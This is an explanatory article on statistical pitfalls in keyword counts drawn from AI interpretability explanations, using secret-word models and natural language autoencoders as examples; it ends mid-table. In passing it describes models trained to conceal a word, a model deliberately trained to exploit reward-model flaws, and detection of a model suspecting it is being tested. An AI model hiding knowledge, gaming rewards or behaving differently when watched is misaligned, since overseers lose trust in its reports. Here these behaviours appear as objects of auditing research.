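# Keyword summaries of sampled AI explanations: telling signal from background word frequency

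## Sampled explanations and the keyword lists made from them

A keyword summary is a list of words offered as characteristic of a set of texts. Linguists make such lists from newspapers, novels and speeches. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models now make them from short descriptions, written by one language model, of the internal state of another model or of a copy of itself. They usually sample many descriptions, count the words and report the frequent ones as a finding about the model under study. But a word can be frequent either because of what the descriptions are about or because the describing model uses it often, whatever it is describing.

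### Activations and explainers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of them, called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language introduction from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes activations as coming between the words that go into a model and the words that come out. Whatever the model computes in between exists only as activations, and some of it never appears in the output.

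An explainer is a language model that writes text about activations, and each text it writes is an explanation. Only one of the two main explainer designs takes a question as input.

In the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, nobody does. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that requests a description of a vector. At one marked place in that prompt, where the numerical code of a word would normally go, the researchers insert the activation. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and has to produce the original activation from them. Training pushes both models to make the reconstruction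 loss small:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is an explanation of it written by the verbalizer, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h from z. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. In the openly released versions, the verbalizer writes a group of candidate explanations for one activation, and training makes the ones that led to a better reconstruction more probable.

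This loss does not reward sentences for being true or even readable. The explanations are readable mostly because both models first train on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text in a warm-up stage, and the style of those summaries persists through later training. After the warm-up, an NLA typically captures 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated captured 60 to 80%.

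The verbalizer samples at temperature 1, which means it picks each next token at random, in proportion to the probability it assigns to that token. Two runs on the same activation therefore produce different texts.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the explanations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The explanations already mentioned a rabbit, and the second line did end in "rabbit". The researchers then edited the explanation to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in activation, and applied that change to the model. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

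Activation oracles are explainers that answer questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave theirs a prompt that names a layer, continues with a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation, and ends with a question, for instance whether the sentiment is positive. At each placeholder they added the activation to the numbers that the oracle already held there, after rescaling it to the same length:

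h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

In this formula, v is the activation from the model under study and h is the oracle's own activation. The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers. They included questions about the instructions at the start of a chat, yes-or-no classifications of a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. The trained oracle accepts free-form questions and tends to answer them even without good grounds, because its training didn't teach it to express doubt. Karvonen and colleagues report that it frequently guesses wrong.

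An older practice is to label features, the recurring components into which a sparse autoencoder splits activations. To label a feature, researchers look up the texts on which it is most active or have a language model describe it, as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*.

### Why researchers sample repeatedly and count

One explanation is weak evidence because explainers confabulate, meaning they make claims that the thing they are explaining doesn't support. For example, one NLA explanation of the couplet quoted a phrase about a white jacket that is nowhere in the prompt. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increase as standard NLA training continues.

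Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading explanations for their themes, and giving more weight to a specific claim when it recurs across several tokens of one transcript, each with its own activation. Drawing twenty explanations of a single activation produces a different kind of repetition. Both kinds help filter out one-off inventions, but not phrases that the explainer attaches to everything, since those recur at every token and in every sample.

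If repetition counts as evidence, a natural next step is to count words. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish to a prompt written in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the explanations of one transcript per language for references to languages. References to the language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, well before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The counts for those other languages give an idea of how often a foreign language appears in the explanations for no good reason.

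A second count in the same work is harder to interpret. It concerns a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Explanations of this model's activations mentioned reward-model terms more and more over the course of NLA training, with a spike about halfway through that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not explain and thought might be noise in the string matching. NLA training changed only the explainer and not the model under study, so both the rise and the spike come from changes in the explainer, even if the rise partly reflects better explanations.

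Repeated sampling can also measure confidence in an oracle's answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) puts the same question to an oracle twenty times and uses the share of the most common answer as the probability that it is right. In the paper's opening example, where the correct answer was "blue", agreement was 75% in a sample where the oracle found the answer and 10% in one where it did not. The oracle stated 100% confidence both times. Of the methods tested, agreement gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers. The paper also finds that when the question is about a secret word, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right answer. The question itself can prompt words about secrecy, whatever the activation contains.

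### Models with a known secret word

A list of frequent words is hard to judge on an ordinary model, because nobody knows in advance what the model's activations encode. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created a test case with a known answer in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, by training it further on a narrow set of conversations modelled on the board game Taboo, in which one player gives hints about a word without saying it. They made twenty such models, each with its own common English noun, such as "moon", "gold" or "smile". The conversations contain hints and wrong guesses but never the word itself, so the model must infer the word to give good hints.

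The result is a secret-word model. To check that the models had learned their words, the researchers gave each model's hints to a different language model, which named the word in at least one of ten attempts for 95% of them. The test case is limited because a secret that another model can guess from the outputs is fairly easy to find. Very narrow training can also leave unnaturally strong traces in the activations. To prevent this in the follow-up work on secret knowledge, Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

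This setup is attractive for keyword work because grading takes no judgement. A researcher records activations from the "moon" model on a prompt that does not mention the moon, gives them to the explainer, and checks whether "moon" appears in the explanation.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this with NLAs in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using twenty secret-word versions of each of four open models. For each prompt, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's to isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, then sampled four explanations of the difference. They measured both the share of explanations that contain the secret word and the share of differences for which at least one of the four explanations contains it.

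Most of the secret words appeared in the explanations, and "book" and "song" scored high. But the researchers also counted how often each model's word appeared in the explanations of all the other models. "Book" was common in those too, and "song" was somewhat less so. For the model whose secret is "book", a list of frequent words contains the right answer but is almost worthless as evidence, because "book" would probably have been on the list even if the secret had been "chair". Blasi Núñez and colleagues conclude that explanations from one fine-tuned model should be compared with those from others before anyone interprets them.

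### Frequency and association

The comparison has a standard mathematical form. Let a be an activation and w a word, and let p(w | a) be the probability that an explanation of a contains w. The share of sampled explanations with the word in them estimates this number, and a list of frequent words is a list sorted by it. What such a list leaves out is the background rate p(w), the probability that an explanation contains w when the activation could be any of those under consideration. It is an average over activations, weighted by how often each one occurs:

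p(w) = Σ p(a) · p(w | a)

The ratio of the two rates is the lift, and the logarithm of the lift is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

lift(w, a) = p(w | a) / p(w)

PMI(w, a) = log₂ [ p(w | a) / p(w) ]

If the explainer uses a word as often for this activation as for activations in general, the lift is 1 and the PMI is 0. If it uses the word less often than usual, the lift is below 1 and the PMI is negative. Two hypothetical words show how much these scores can differ from raw frequency.

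| Word | Rate for this activation | Background rate | Lift | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "structured" | 60% | 60% | 1 | 0 bits |
| "harbour" | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 3.3 bits |

A frequency list puts "structured" near the top, although the word carries no information about this activation, and may well leave out "harbour". By Bayes' rule, the lift also equals p(a | w) / p(a), the factor by which seeing the word w multiplies the probability that a was the activation behind the explanation. Suppose a reader knows that an explanation belongs to one of 200 equally likely activations, so each starts at 0.5%. If the explanation contains "structured", the probability of this activation stays at 0.5%. If it contains "harbour", the probability rises to 5%.

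In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, each copy to conceal one word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), and generated one NLA explanation at every token of their transcripts. Where the three copies of a model had read identical text, explanations named the copy's own secret word at 12 to 25% of positions, depending on the model, and either of the other two words at 2.8% at most. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B had similar own-word rates, 12.2% and 13.5%, but their rates for the other two words were 2.8% and 0.27%. The own word was therefore about four times as frequent as the other two together for Qwen and fifty times as frequent for Llama.

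"Lift" here means the ratio of two rates, but in the study of "moon", "ship" and "snow" it means the difference between them. By that definition, the lift of "harbour" would be 4.5 percentage points instead of 10. Also, p(w) is defined only once someone chooses which activations to average over. In practice, researchers estimate it from a reference corpus, which can be a second set of explanations or other texts, and a different corpus can give the same word a different lift.

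### Three questions about a frequent word

A keyword count raises three separate questions: whether the word appears more often than its background rate, whether the difference is larger than sampling error, and whether the word is true of the activation. People who publish keyword counts often make the mistake of answering one of these questions and drawing a conclusion about another.

Lift only indicates whether a word is above background, and its formula treats both rates as known, although in practice they are estimates. With twenty explanations of an activation, a 5% rate means the word appeared in one of them. A word with a background rate of 0.5% and no connection to the activation has about a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in twenty independent explanations. If the explainer's vocabulary has 2,000 such words, about 190 of them will appear by luck, each with an apparent lift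 of 10 or more. In a thousand independent explanations, the same rates would mean about fifty occurrences instead of the expected five, which luck could not plausibly explain. But explanations from one transcript are not independent, so a thousand of them can provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

A word can pass both tests and still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an NLA explanation that correctly identified a passage's subject as Korean historical records but cited the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a specific source that the passage does not include. If the explainer made this mistake repeatedly, "Sillok" would have a very high lift, since hardly any other activation would prompt it, and more sampling would not expose the mistake.

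The same gap exists for whole explanations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev on a closely related kind of explainer, whose texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activations directly, still classified the same activations better than the explainer did. Chalnev took the high retrieval score mostly as confirmation that the training cycle works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good. High lift can be read the same way, because lift also measures how well words distinguish activations.

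A word can also be accurate even if its lift is low. If every text in a collection is in English, the word "English" may be accurate in every explanation and have a lift of exactly 1. A low lift means only that the word's frequency gives no reason to connect it with this activation in particular.

With a secret-word model, researchers can check whether a word on the list is correct by comparing it with the word they chose. An ordinary activation has no known answer, so the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the explanations.

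## Deciding what to count and over which explanations

A researcher could use a word count to try to support the claim that an activation encodes a rabbit, that the model suspected a test in a set of transcripts, or that fine-tuning taught the model about the moon. Each claim needs a different sample of explanations, so the researcher has to choose the claim before sampling.

### Matching the sample to the claim

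To make a claim about a single activation, the researcher needs many explanations of that activation. The explainer samples each one independently from the same input, so fifty give a reasonable estimate of p(w | a). They don't show what the model represents at the next token or in another transcript.

For a claim about a set of transcripts, adding transcripts usually helps more than adding explanations per transcript. The counts of language references for Claude Opus 4.6 covered only five transcripts, which is enough to show what happened in those conversations but is weak evidence of how often the model switches language. The choice of tokens also matters. On one safety test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and apparently missed the short stretch in which the model openly wrote that it was being tested.

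To support a claim about how two models differ, a researcher has to give both models the same text and compare them at the same token positions. Even then, the sample may contain far fewer distinct activations than it seems to, because an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave their secret-word models twenty prompts, but the same instructions came before every prompt, so each model's activations over those instructions were identical all twenty times. With four explanations per prompt, they had eighty explanations of a single activation difference at each of those positions. Hit rates there were mostly all or nothing.

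The group avoided a similar problem with an activation oracle for Qwen2.5-7B. The default procedure took the first few tokens of each prompt, which are always the same built-in opening for that model, so the language-model agent judging the results would have received twenty copies of one reading.

The number of models can also limit precision. In a later experiment, the same researchers tracked seven secret-word models over two training runs, so one model switching from failure to success in one run raised the average hit rate by about 7 percentage points.

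### Occurrences or explanations

The published explanation for the line break in Claude's couplet contains the word "rabbit" twelve times. Counting occurrences gives this one explanation as much weight as twelve explanations that each use the word once. Document frequency is the share of explanations that contain a word at least once, so this explanation counts only once.

Document frequency, the number of explanations that contain a word, is usually the better choice here. Each explanation is one draw from the explainer, and an explainer that mentions rabbits once tends to mention them again in the same explanation. Characters' names repeat in novels in the same way, so *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* (2026), a study of masculinity in English-language fiction, removes any term that occurs in at most 10% of documents but at least 20 times in one of them. That filter works for names in novels,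 but a researcher who pooled all explanations of one activation into a single document and applied it could easily delete "rabbit", the word the summary should report.

### Words, phrases and lists

The count also depends on which strings are treated as the word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ignored capitals and required a whole word, so "dancer" was not a hit for "dance". This strict rule would also miss "rabbits", which occurs once in the couplet's explanation. Matching the letters anywhere is too loose, because "ship", one of the secret words, is part of "relationship". A third option is to count lemmas, or dictionary forms, so that "rabbits" counts as "rabbit". But "leaves" can be the plural of "leaf", another secret word, or a form of the verb "leave", and the software can only infer which from context.

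Synonym groups catch paraphrases, but each added word raises the background rate. Besides the secret words, Blasi Núñez and colleagues searched for signs that a model was concealing something. Their list, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, includes "hint", "clue", "conceal", "secret" and "reveal". Most of the patterns match parts of words, so "secret" also matches "secretary". "Reveal" matches the couplet's explanation three times because the explainer describes the second line as a humorous reveal. The list would therefore count this explanation as evidence of concealment, although the couplet is about a rabbit. The researchers advise caution with results from this list because they depend on its exact contents.

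Phrases are more precise than single words but rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give examples of explanations that suggest Claude suspects a test, and of others that don't. One of the former describes "a safety evaluation context", while one of the latter mentions "careful evaluation of multiple sources". Counting the word "evaluation" would include both. Counting the phrase "safety evaluation" would include only the first, but would miss a third explanation that names SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and never uses the word "evaluation".

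All of this assumes that the researcher knows which words to look for. A search with a fixed list can only find the words on it, so a list of languages without Arabic would have found nothing unusual in the Arabic transcript. With an open vocabulary, every word in the explanations is a candidate. This can reveal words the researcher didn't expect, but it also creates thousands of chances for a word to stand out by luck. It also requires preprocessing decisions, such as whether to drop stop words like "the" and "of", whether to merge inflected forms, and how rare or common a word may be. *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* keeps only terms that appear in at least 25 documents and in no more than 65% of them. Applied to explanations, the upper limit would remove many scaffold words, which are part of the explainer's habitual format. It would also remove the right answer for any secret-word model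 whose explanations name the word 70% of the time.

Denny and Spirling (2018) showed in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning* that such decisions profoundly affect the results when political scientists analyze real texts with unsupervised methods, which learn without correct labels. They argue that theory is typically too vague to settle which words to keep, and that advice from supervised work, which uses labels, doesn't necessarily apply. They offer a statistical procedure and software for checking how much a finding changes under different preprocessing.

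Keyword summaries of ordinary activations are in the same position. Secret-word models do have labels, but preprocessing tuned on them to recover a concealed noun may work badly for other purposes. For instance, keeping only nouns would help to find "moon" but would discard most of the words an explanation uses to describe suspicion.

### Negation, quotation and graders

A string match shows only that the string is present, so "no sign of deception" counts as a match for "deception". Removing stop words makes such negations harder to notice afterwards, because many standard lists include "no" and "not".

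Quotation also causes errors, because NLA explanations sometimes copy sentences from the input, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe. If a user asks about deception and the explanation quotes the question, the count includes the user's word. Comparing the explanation with the input up to the token in question works better than deleting everything inside quotation marks, which would remove too much. Nine of the twelve "rabbits" in the couplet's explanation are inside quotation marks, mostly in lines of verse that the explainer made up. The explainer may have copied "carrot" from the couplet's first line, but it can't have copied "rabbit", which does not occur there.

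Instead of string matching, a language model can read each explanation and decide whether it expresses the idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to identify suspicion of being tested. The hard part was separating explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format. Their grader agreed with hand labels on 97% of 186 explanations.

A grader can also have trouble with negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that models score poorly on negated prompts, even though measurements of their internal states show that they react to the negation. The results in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) are more encouraging. There, a model graded answers to negated questions, which is closer to grading explanations, and its verdicts closely tracked human judgement on 240 examples. Still, it makes sense to deliberately include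 negated and quoted mentions in the hand-labelled set, since a grader can reach 97% agreement overall and fail on every sentence of a rare type.

The grader also needs a precise question. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instructs its grader to score answers from 0 to 4 against the source text and to ignore format. A wrong name of the right type scores 0, as does a generic statement. Unlike a word count, which measures whether an explanation mentions something, this score measures whether an answer is correct. A grader that looks for "correct mentions of deception" mixes the two, so a low score could mean that the explainer rarely mentions deception or that it is usually wrong when it does.

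### Two hit rates

With several explanations per activation, there are two ways to turn hits into a rate. Suppose there are N activations with K explanations each. Let m(z, k) be 1 if the k-th explanation of activation z contains the word, and 0 otherwise. Then

mean hit rate = (1 / NK) · Σ_z Σ_k m(z, k)

any-of-K hit rate = (1 / N) · Σ_z max_k m(z, k)

The mean hit rate is the share of all explanations that contain the word. The any-of-K rate is the share of activations for which at least one of the K explanations contains the word, since the maximum over k is then 1. This rate describes how often an auditor would succeed by reading all K explanations and following up every lead.

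The any-of-K rate is higher, often by a lot. If an explanation contains the word with probability p, it lacks the word with probability 1 − p. For independent explanations these probabilities multiply, so all K lack the word with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability P that at least one contains it is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

and, going backwards,

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/K)

For example, "book" had an any-of-4 rate of 40% for Qwen2.5-7B in explanations of models with some other secret word. By the second formula, that is about 12% of single explanations. Both numbers describe how often the explainer uses the word, but 40% is much easier to mistake for a discovery.

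Raising K also hides real differences. Take two hypothetical words, one that the activation prompts in 60% of explanations and one with a rate of 12%:

| Explanations per activation (K) | First word | Second word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 12% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 97% | 40% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 1.1 |
| 50 | 100% | 99.8% | 1.0 |

With enough explanations per activation, any word that the explainer uses occasionally reaches an any-of-K rate of 100%. The mean hit rate is safer for comparisons. A researcher who prefers the any-of-K rate has to use the same K for the target and reference corpora.

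Longer explanations inflate document frequency in the same way. The prompt for Anthropic's own NLAs specifies four or five text snippets, while the prompt that Blasi Núñez and colleagues used with the open models specifies two or three. If a word has an independent 5% chance of appearing in each snippet, it will be in 10 to 14% of the shorter explanations and 19 to 23% of the longer ones.

To compare studies with different K, researchers can borrow an estimator from code generation, where the any-of-K rate has the name pass@k. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, if c of n explanations contain the word, the estimate is

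1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With two hits in twenty explanations, it gives 36.8% for K = 4. Putting the observed rate of 10% straight into the earlier formula gives 34.4%, and that shortcut is too low on average. The estimator needs at least K explanations, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that no unbiased estimate is possible with fewer.

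### When hits come in groups

The conversion from 40% to 12% assumes one rate for every activation, but an explainer may write "book" constantly for some activations and never for others. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses the fact that 1 − (1 − p)^K is concave, which means it rises more slowly as p grows. Variation between activations therefore lowers the any-of-K rate for a given average. If half the activations have a rate of 24% and the other half 0%, the average is still 12%, but the any-of-4 rate is 33%. If the explainer writes the word every time for 12% of activations and never for the rest, the any-of-4 rate is also 12%. An any-of-4 rate of 40% is therefore consistent with any average from 12% to 40%.

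The same caution applies even more to tokens from one transcript, because they share most of their context. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a similar mistake in code evaluation. The pass@k formula is meant for independent attempts at a problem, but some people apply it to the separate test cases of a single attempt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as showing suspicion of a test if the grader flagged at least one of 50 tokens, a rule they call arbitrary. Under this rule, 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%) were counted. If tokens were flagged independently, that would mean a rate of about 0.08% per token. But both transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the flagged tokens probably came in groups. If the grader had flagged ten tokens in each, the rate would have been 20 of 2,500 tokens, or 0.8%, which is ten times as high.

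The rule also makes heavy demands on the grader. One that wrongly flagged 3% of explanations, independently, would flag 78% of transcripts.

### What to fix before looking at the data

The order of decisions matters because many of these choices are defensible, and a researcher who has already seen the counts can defend whichever one produced the nicer list. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out that showing an analysis to be justifiable does not answer the question of whether someone picked it for its result. It recommends deciding in advance, and preferably registering the decision publicly. For a keyword count, the plan should state:

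- the claim, and whether it concerns an activation, a set of transcripts or a difference between models
- the prompts, the token positions, the number of explanations per activation and the sampling temperature
- the reference corpus, with the same settings
- the matching rule, including what happens to inflected forms, negated mentions and words that occur in the input
- the word list or, for an open vocabulary, the preprocessing and the frequency limits
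- the grader's instructions, if there is a grader, and the hand-labelled examples that will test it
- the hit rate, and K if it is an any-of-K rate

Writing a good matching rule requires reading some explanations first, so it is best to develop the rules on a small pilot sample and leave that sample out of the final count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with a grader that scored reports from automated audits. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the instructions until the grader matched their judgements, then froze it and applied it to every run. Agreement on those 22 reports is weak evidence of accuracy, since the researchers tuned the grader to produce it. A proper test would have used a fresh set of hand-labelled reports.

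When a problem shows up only in the full data, Data Colada advises showing that the result does not depend on how the researcher dealt with it. Six choices with two options each, such as whole words or lemmas and mean or any-of-K rate, produce 64 possible lists, which a computer can make from the same explanations in minutes. If "harbour" is on 60 of the lists, its inclusion hardly depends on these choices. If it is on only five, the researcher should report which settings put it there.

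## Where background words come from

An explainer can use a word often because it learned a fixed format in training, because language models in general overuse the word, because the question contained it, or because it is a safe answer to almost anything. Each cause produces a different pattern in the counts.

### The format learned in training

An NLA first trains on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in response to a long, specific prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude a snippet of text and asked for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. Claude had to put the most important feature first, describe each one in about 5 to 15 words, and use the last one to describe the very end of the snippet. For inspiration, the prompt listed types of feature, such as structural constraints, register and genre, each with a sample description.

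Some of that wording can be traced through the process. One sample in the prompt reads "formal academic tone maintained throughout using passive voice", and Claude's published summary of a passage on Korean history includes "formal historical chronicle style maintained through passive constructions". If "maintained" appears on a keyword list for this NLA, it may have come from the researchers' prompt by way of Claude's summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is leading, since it has Claude imagine a model's internal processing, and that this introduces unknown biases.

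The explanation of the rabbit couplet has the same format. Its paragraphs open with labels containing words like "structure", "format" and "template", and the last one begins with "Final token". The open verbalizer for Gemma 3 12B writes a shorter version, nearly always in three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from the context with a comment on it, and the role of the current token. In a sample of 20,000 explanations for chat tokens and 20,000 for tokens from other text, about 80% of the chat explanations opened with "Structured", compared with 7% of the others.

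"Structured" therefore has no single background rate. If the reference corpus contains only chats, the rate is 80% and the word's lift in another set of chats will be about 1. If the corpus is half chats and half other text, the rate is 43.5% and the lift is 1.8. If it contains no chats, the lift is 11, higher than that of "harbour" in the earlier example. A researcher who compared suspicious conversations with ordinary web pages would find "structured" near the top of the list only because the word is more common in chats than on web pages.

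Position helps identify format words. "Structured" opens the explanation and "Final token" opens the last paragraph, while a word about the subject can appear anywhere. Tabulating where each frequent word occurs takes little effort and catches much of the format vocabulary.

### Why some habits survive training

After the warm-up, the reward depends on reconstruction, and some useless words disappear. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses an experiment in which Zhang and Turner trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and varied only the warm-up summaries. In one version, every summary ended with the irrelevant sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every explanation, but reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 iterations, or 12% of the run.

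In the "I love Carthage" version, Claude worked its affection for the city into the descriptions themselves, for instance by comparing a list to Carthage's merchant networks. This was only slightly harder to remove. After 100 iterations, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 iterations, 0.6% did. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned it, neither with affection.

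The likely reason is that explanations in this setup can't exceed 150 tokens. The sentence about Carthage uses about ten of them and gives the reconstructor no information, so the verbalizer gets a higher reward by using those tokens for something that varies with the activation.

"Structured" does vary with the activation. If half the activations come from chats, telling the two kinds apart takes 1 bit of information. The amount that the word supplies on average is its mutual information with the kind of text:

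I = H(0.435) − ½ · [ H(0.80) + H(0.07) ] = 0.988 − 0.544 = 0.44 bits

where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about an event with probability p. For a sentence that is in every explanation, the same calculation gives 0. "Structured" can thus help the reconstructor while being useless to a researcher who already knows that the activation came from a chat.

The benefit of format paragraphs seems small, though. Deleting the first two of the three paragraphs in the Gemma explanations harmed reconstruction only a little, while deleting the last one harmed it a lot. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA whose warm-up summaries consisted only of the last paragraph, and it captured 67% of the variance, close to the standard version's 70%. Still, the reconstructor uses the other paragraphs, since replacing paragraphs with ones from a randomly chosen explanation was consistently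 worse than deleting them.

A small benefit may be enough because changing the style has a cost. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the penalty that keeps the explanations readable. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, to compare the verbalizer's next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm-up. In simplified form, training maximizes

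average of −‖h − AR(z)‖² − β · KL(current verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after warm-up)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty alone can't explain why format words survive, since it should also have protected the Carthage sentence, which was part of the starting style. But a word that helps reconstruction a little and is costly to drop has two reasons to stay.

Training for reconstruction can also remove words that a researcher wants. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested whether the explanations named a plausible technique for a maths problem or helped to date a book. Both scores improved early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the explanations dropped details that helped reconstruction little in favour of details that helped it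 more.

They also tried a different reward, where a language model checked the explanations, rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. When they used it throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is hard to prove false. They ended up training for 500 iterations without it and then 50 with it, which made checkable claims substantially more accurate. If they had used it throughout, a keyword count would probably have found more words like "possibly" and "general" for every activation.

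### The vocabulary of language models

Even without a special format, a verbalizer starts as an ordinary language model and learns from text that another one wrote. The largest study of the words this brings with it is about biomedical research. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analyzed 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word and year they computed the document frequency p. They then estimated the frequency q that they would have expected in 2024 if earlier trends had continued:

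q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 · max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

Kobak and colleagues left out 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could already have affected it. Their formula also never projects a decline, which makes the estimates of excess use conservative. They measured the excess as a gap, p − q, and as a ratio, p / q. The ratio highlights rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as frequent as expected, and "underscores", which was 14 times as frequent. The gap highlights common words such as "potential", which appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, and "crucial", with 3.7 points.

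Using their thresholds, Kobak and colleagues found 454 excess words in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. The pandemic's excess words were almost all content words like "remdesivir", whereas 379 of those in 2024 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives. If 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected contain "potential", at least about 5.2% of abstracts went through a language model. Kobak and colleagues raised this lower bound to 13.5% by combining many style words.

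Kobak and colleagues' word list is of limited use for explanations. A verbalizer that writes in clipped labels may never produce "delves", and the words it uses most include nouns like "tone" and "format", so keeping only nouns would not remove them. Their study design is more useful than the list, because it identifies style words by comparing their frequency with an expected frequency, without assuming how a language model sounds. But it can't identify why a word became more common. As they point out, some authors may have picked up the new words and used them in their own writing.

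Different models may overuse the same words, so running a second explainer may not filter them out. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 language models' answers to 100 open-ended requests. Models from different families often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long passages in common. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models and found the same effect in most of the 13 languages it covered.

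The strength of the effect depends on the baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less alike. Even when answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% of pairs passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request explains much of the apparent similarity but not all of it. All of an NLA's explanations also answer the same request, so agreement between two explainers on a word is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, particularly if both explainers learned from Claude's summaries.

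### Words from the question

The wording of a question can affect an activation oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted the oracles' test scores by about 10% in either direction. In one test, they could ask why the assistant had given its answer or whether it had done so out of ethical concern. If "ethical" appears often in replies to the second question, it probably comes from the question's wording.

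The oracle can also build a false explanation around the question. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such inventions harder to untangle than those of an NLA, which gets no comparable cue. They give more weight to a word that appears unprompted.

A researcher can find words that come from the question by asking several questions about the same activation and the same question about many activations. A word is background if it changes with the question but stays the same when the activation changes. A keyword count therefore shouldn't compare answers to different questions, since a word that appears in only one of the questions would have an inflated count in the answers to that question.

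Sometimes an oracle doesn't answer the question at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained some of their oracles to reproduce the text just before an activation. In one test, those trained on two or three million such examples kept trying to reproduce the text instead of answering. Frequent words in their output would come mainly from the transcript, whatever the researcher asked.

### Generic words that displace the answer

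When an oracle has to name a secret word, it often answers "secret". In their study of oracle confidence, Torrielli and colleagues asked four oracles about models with twenty different secret words, collecting 6,000 samples per oracle. They compared free-text answers with forced choice, in which they computed the probability the oracle assigned to each of the twenty words and took the most probable one.

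| Oracle | Correct, free text | Correct, forced choice | Wrong free-text answers that name none of the 20 words | Share of those that forced choice gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 98% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 100% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 100% | 32% |

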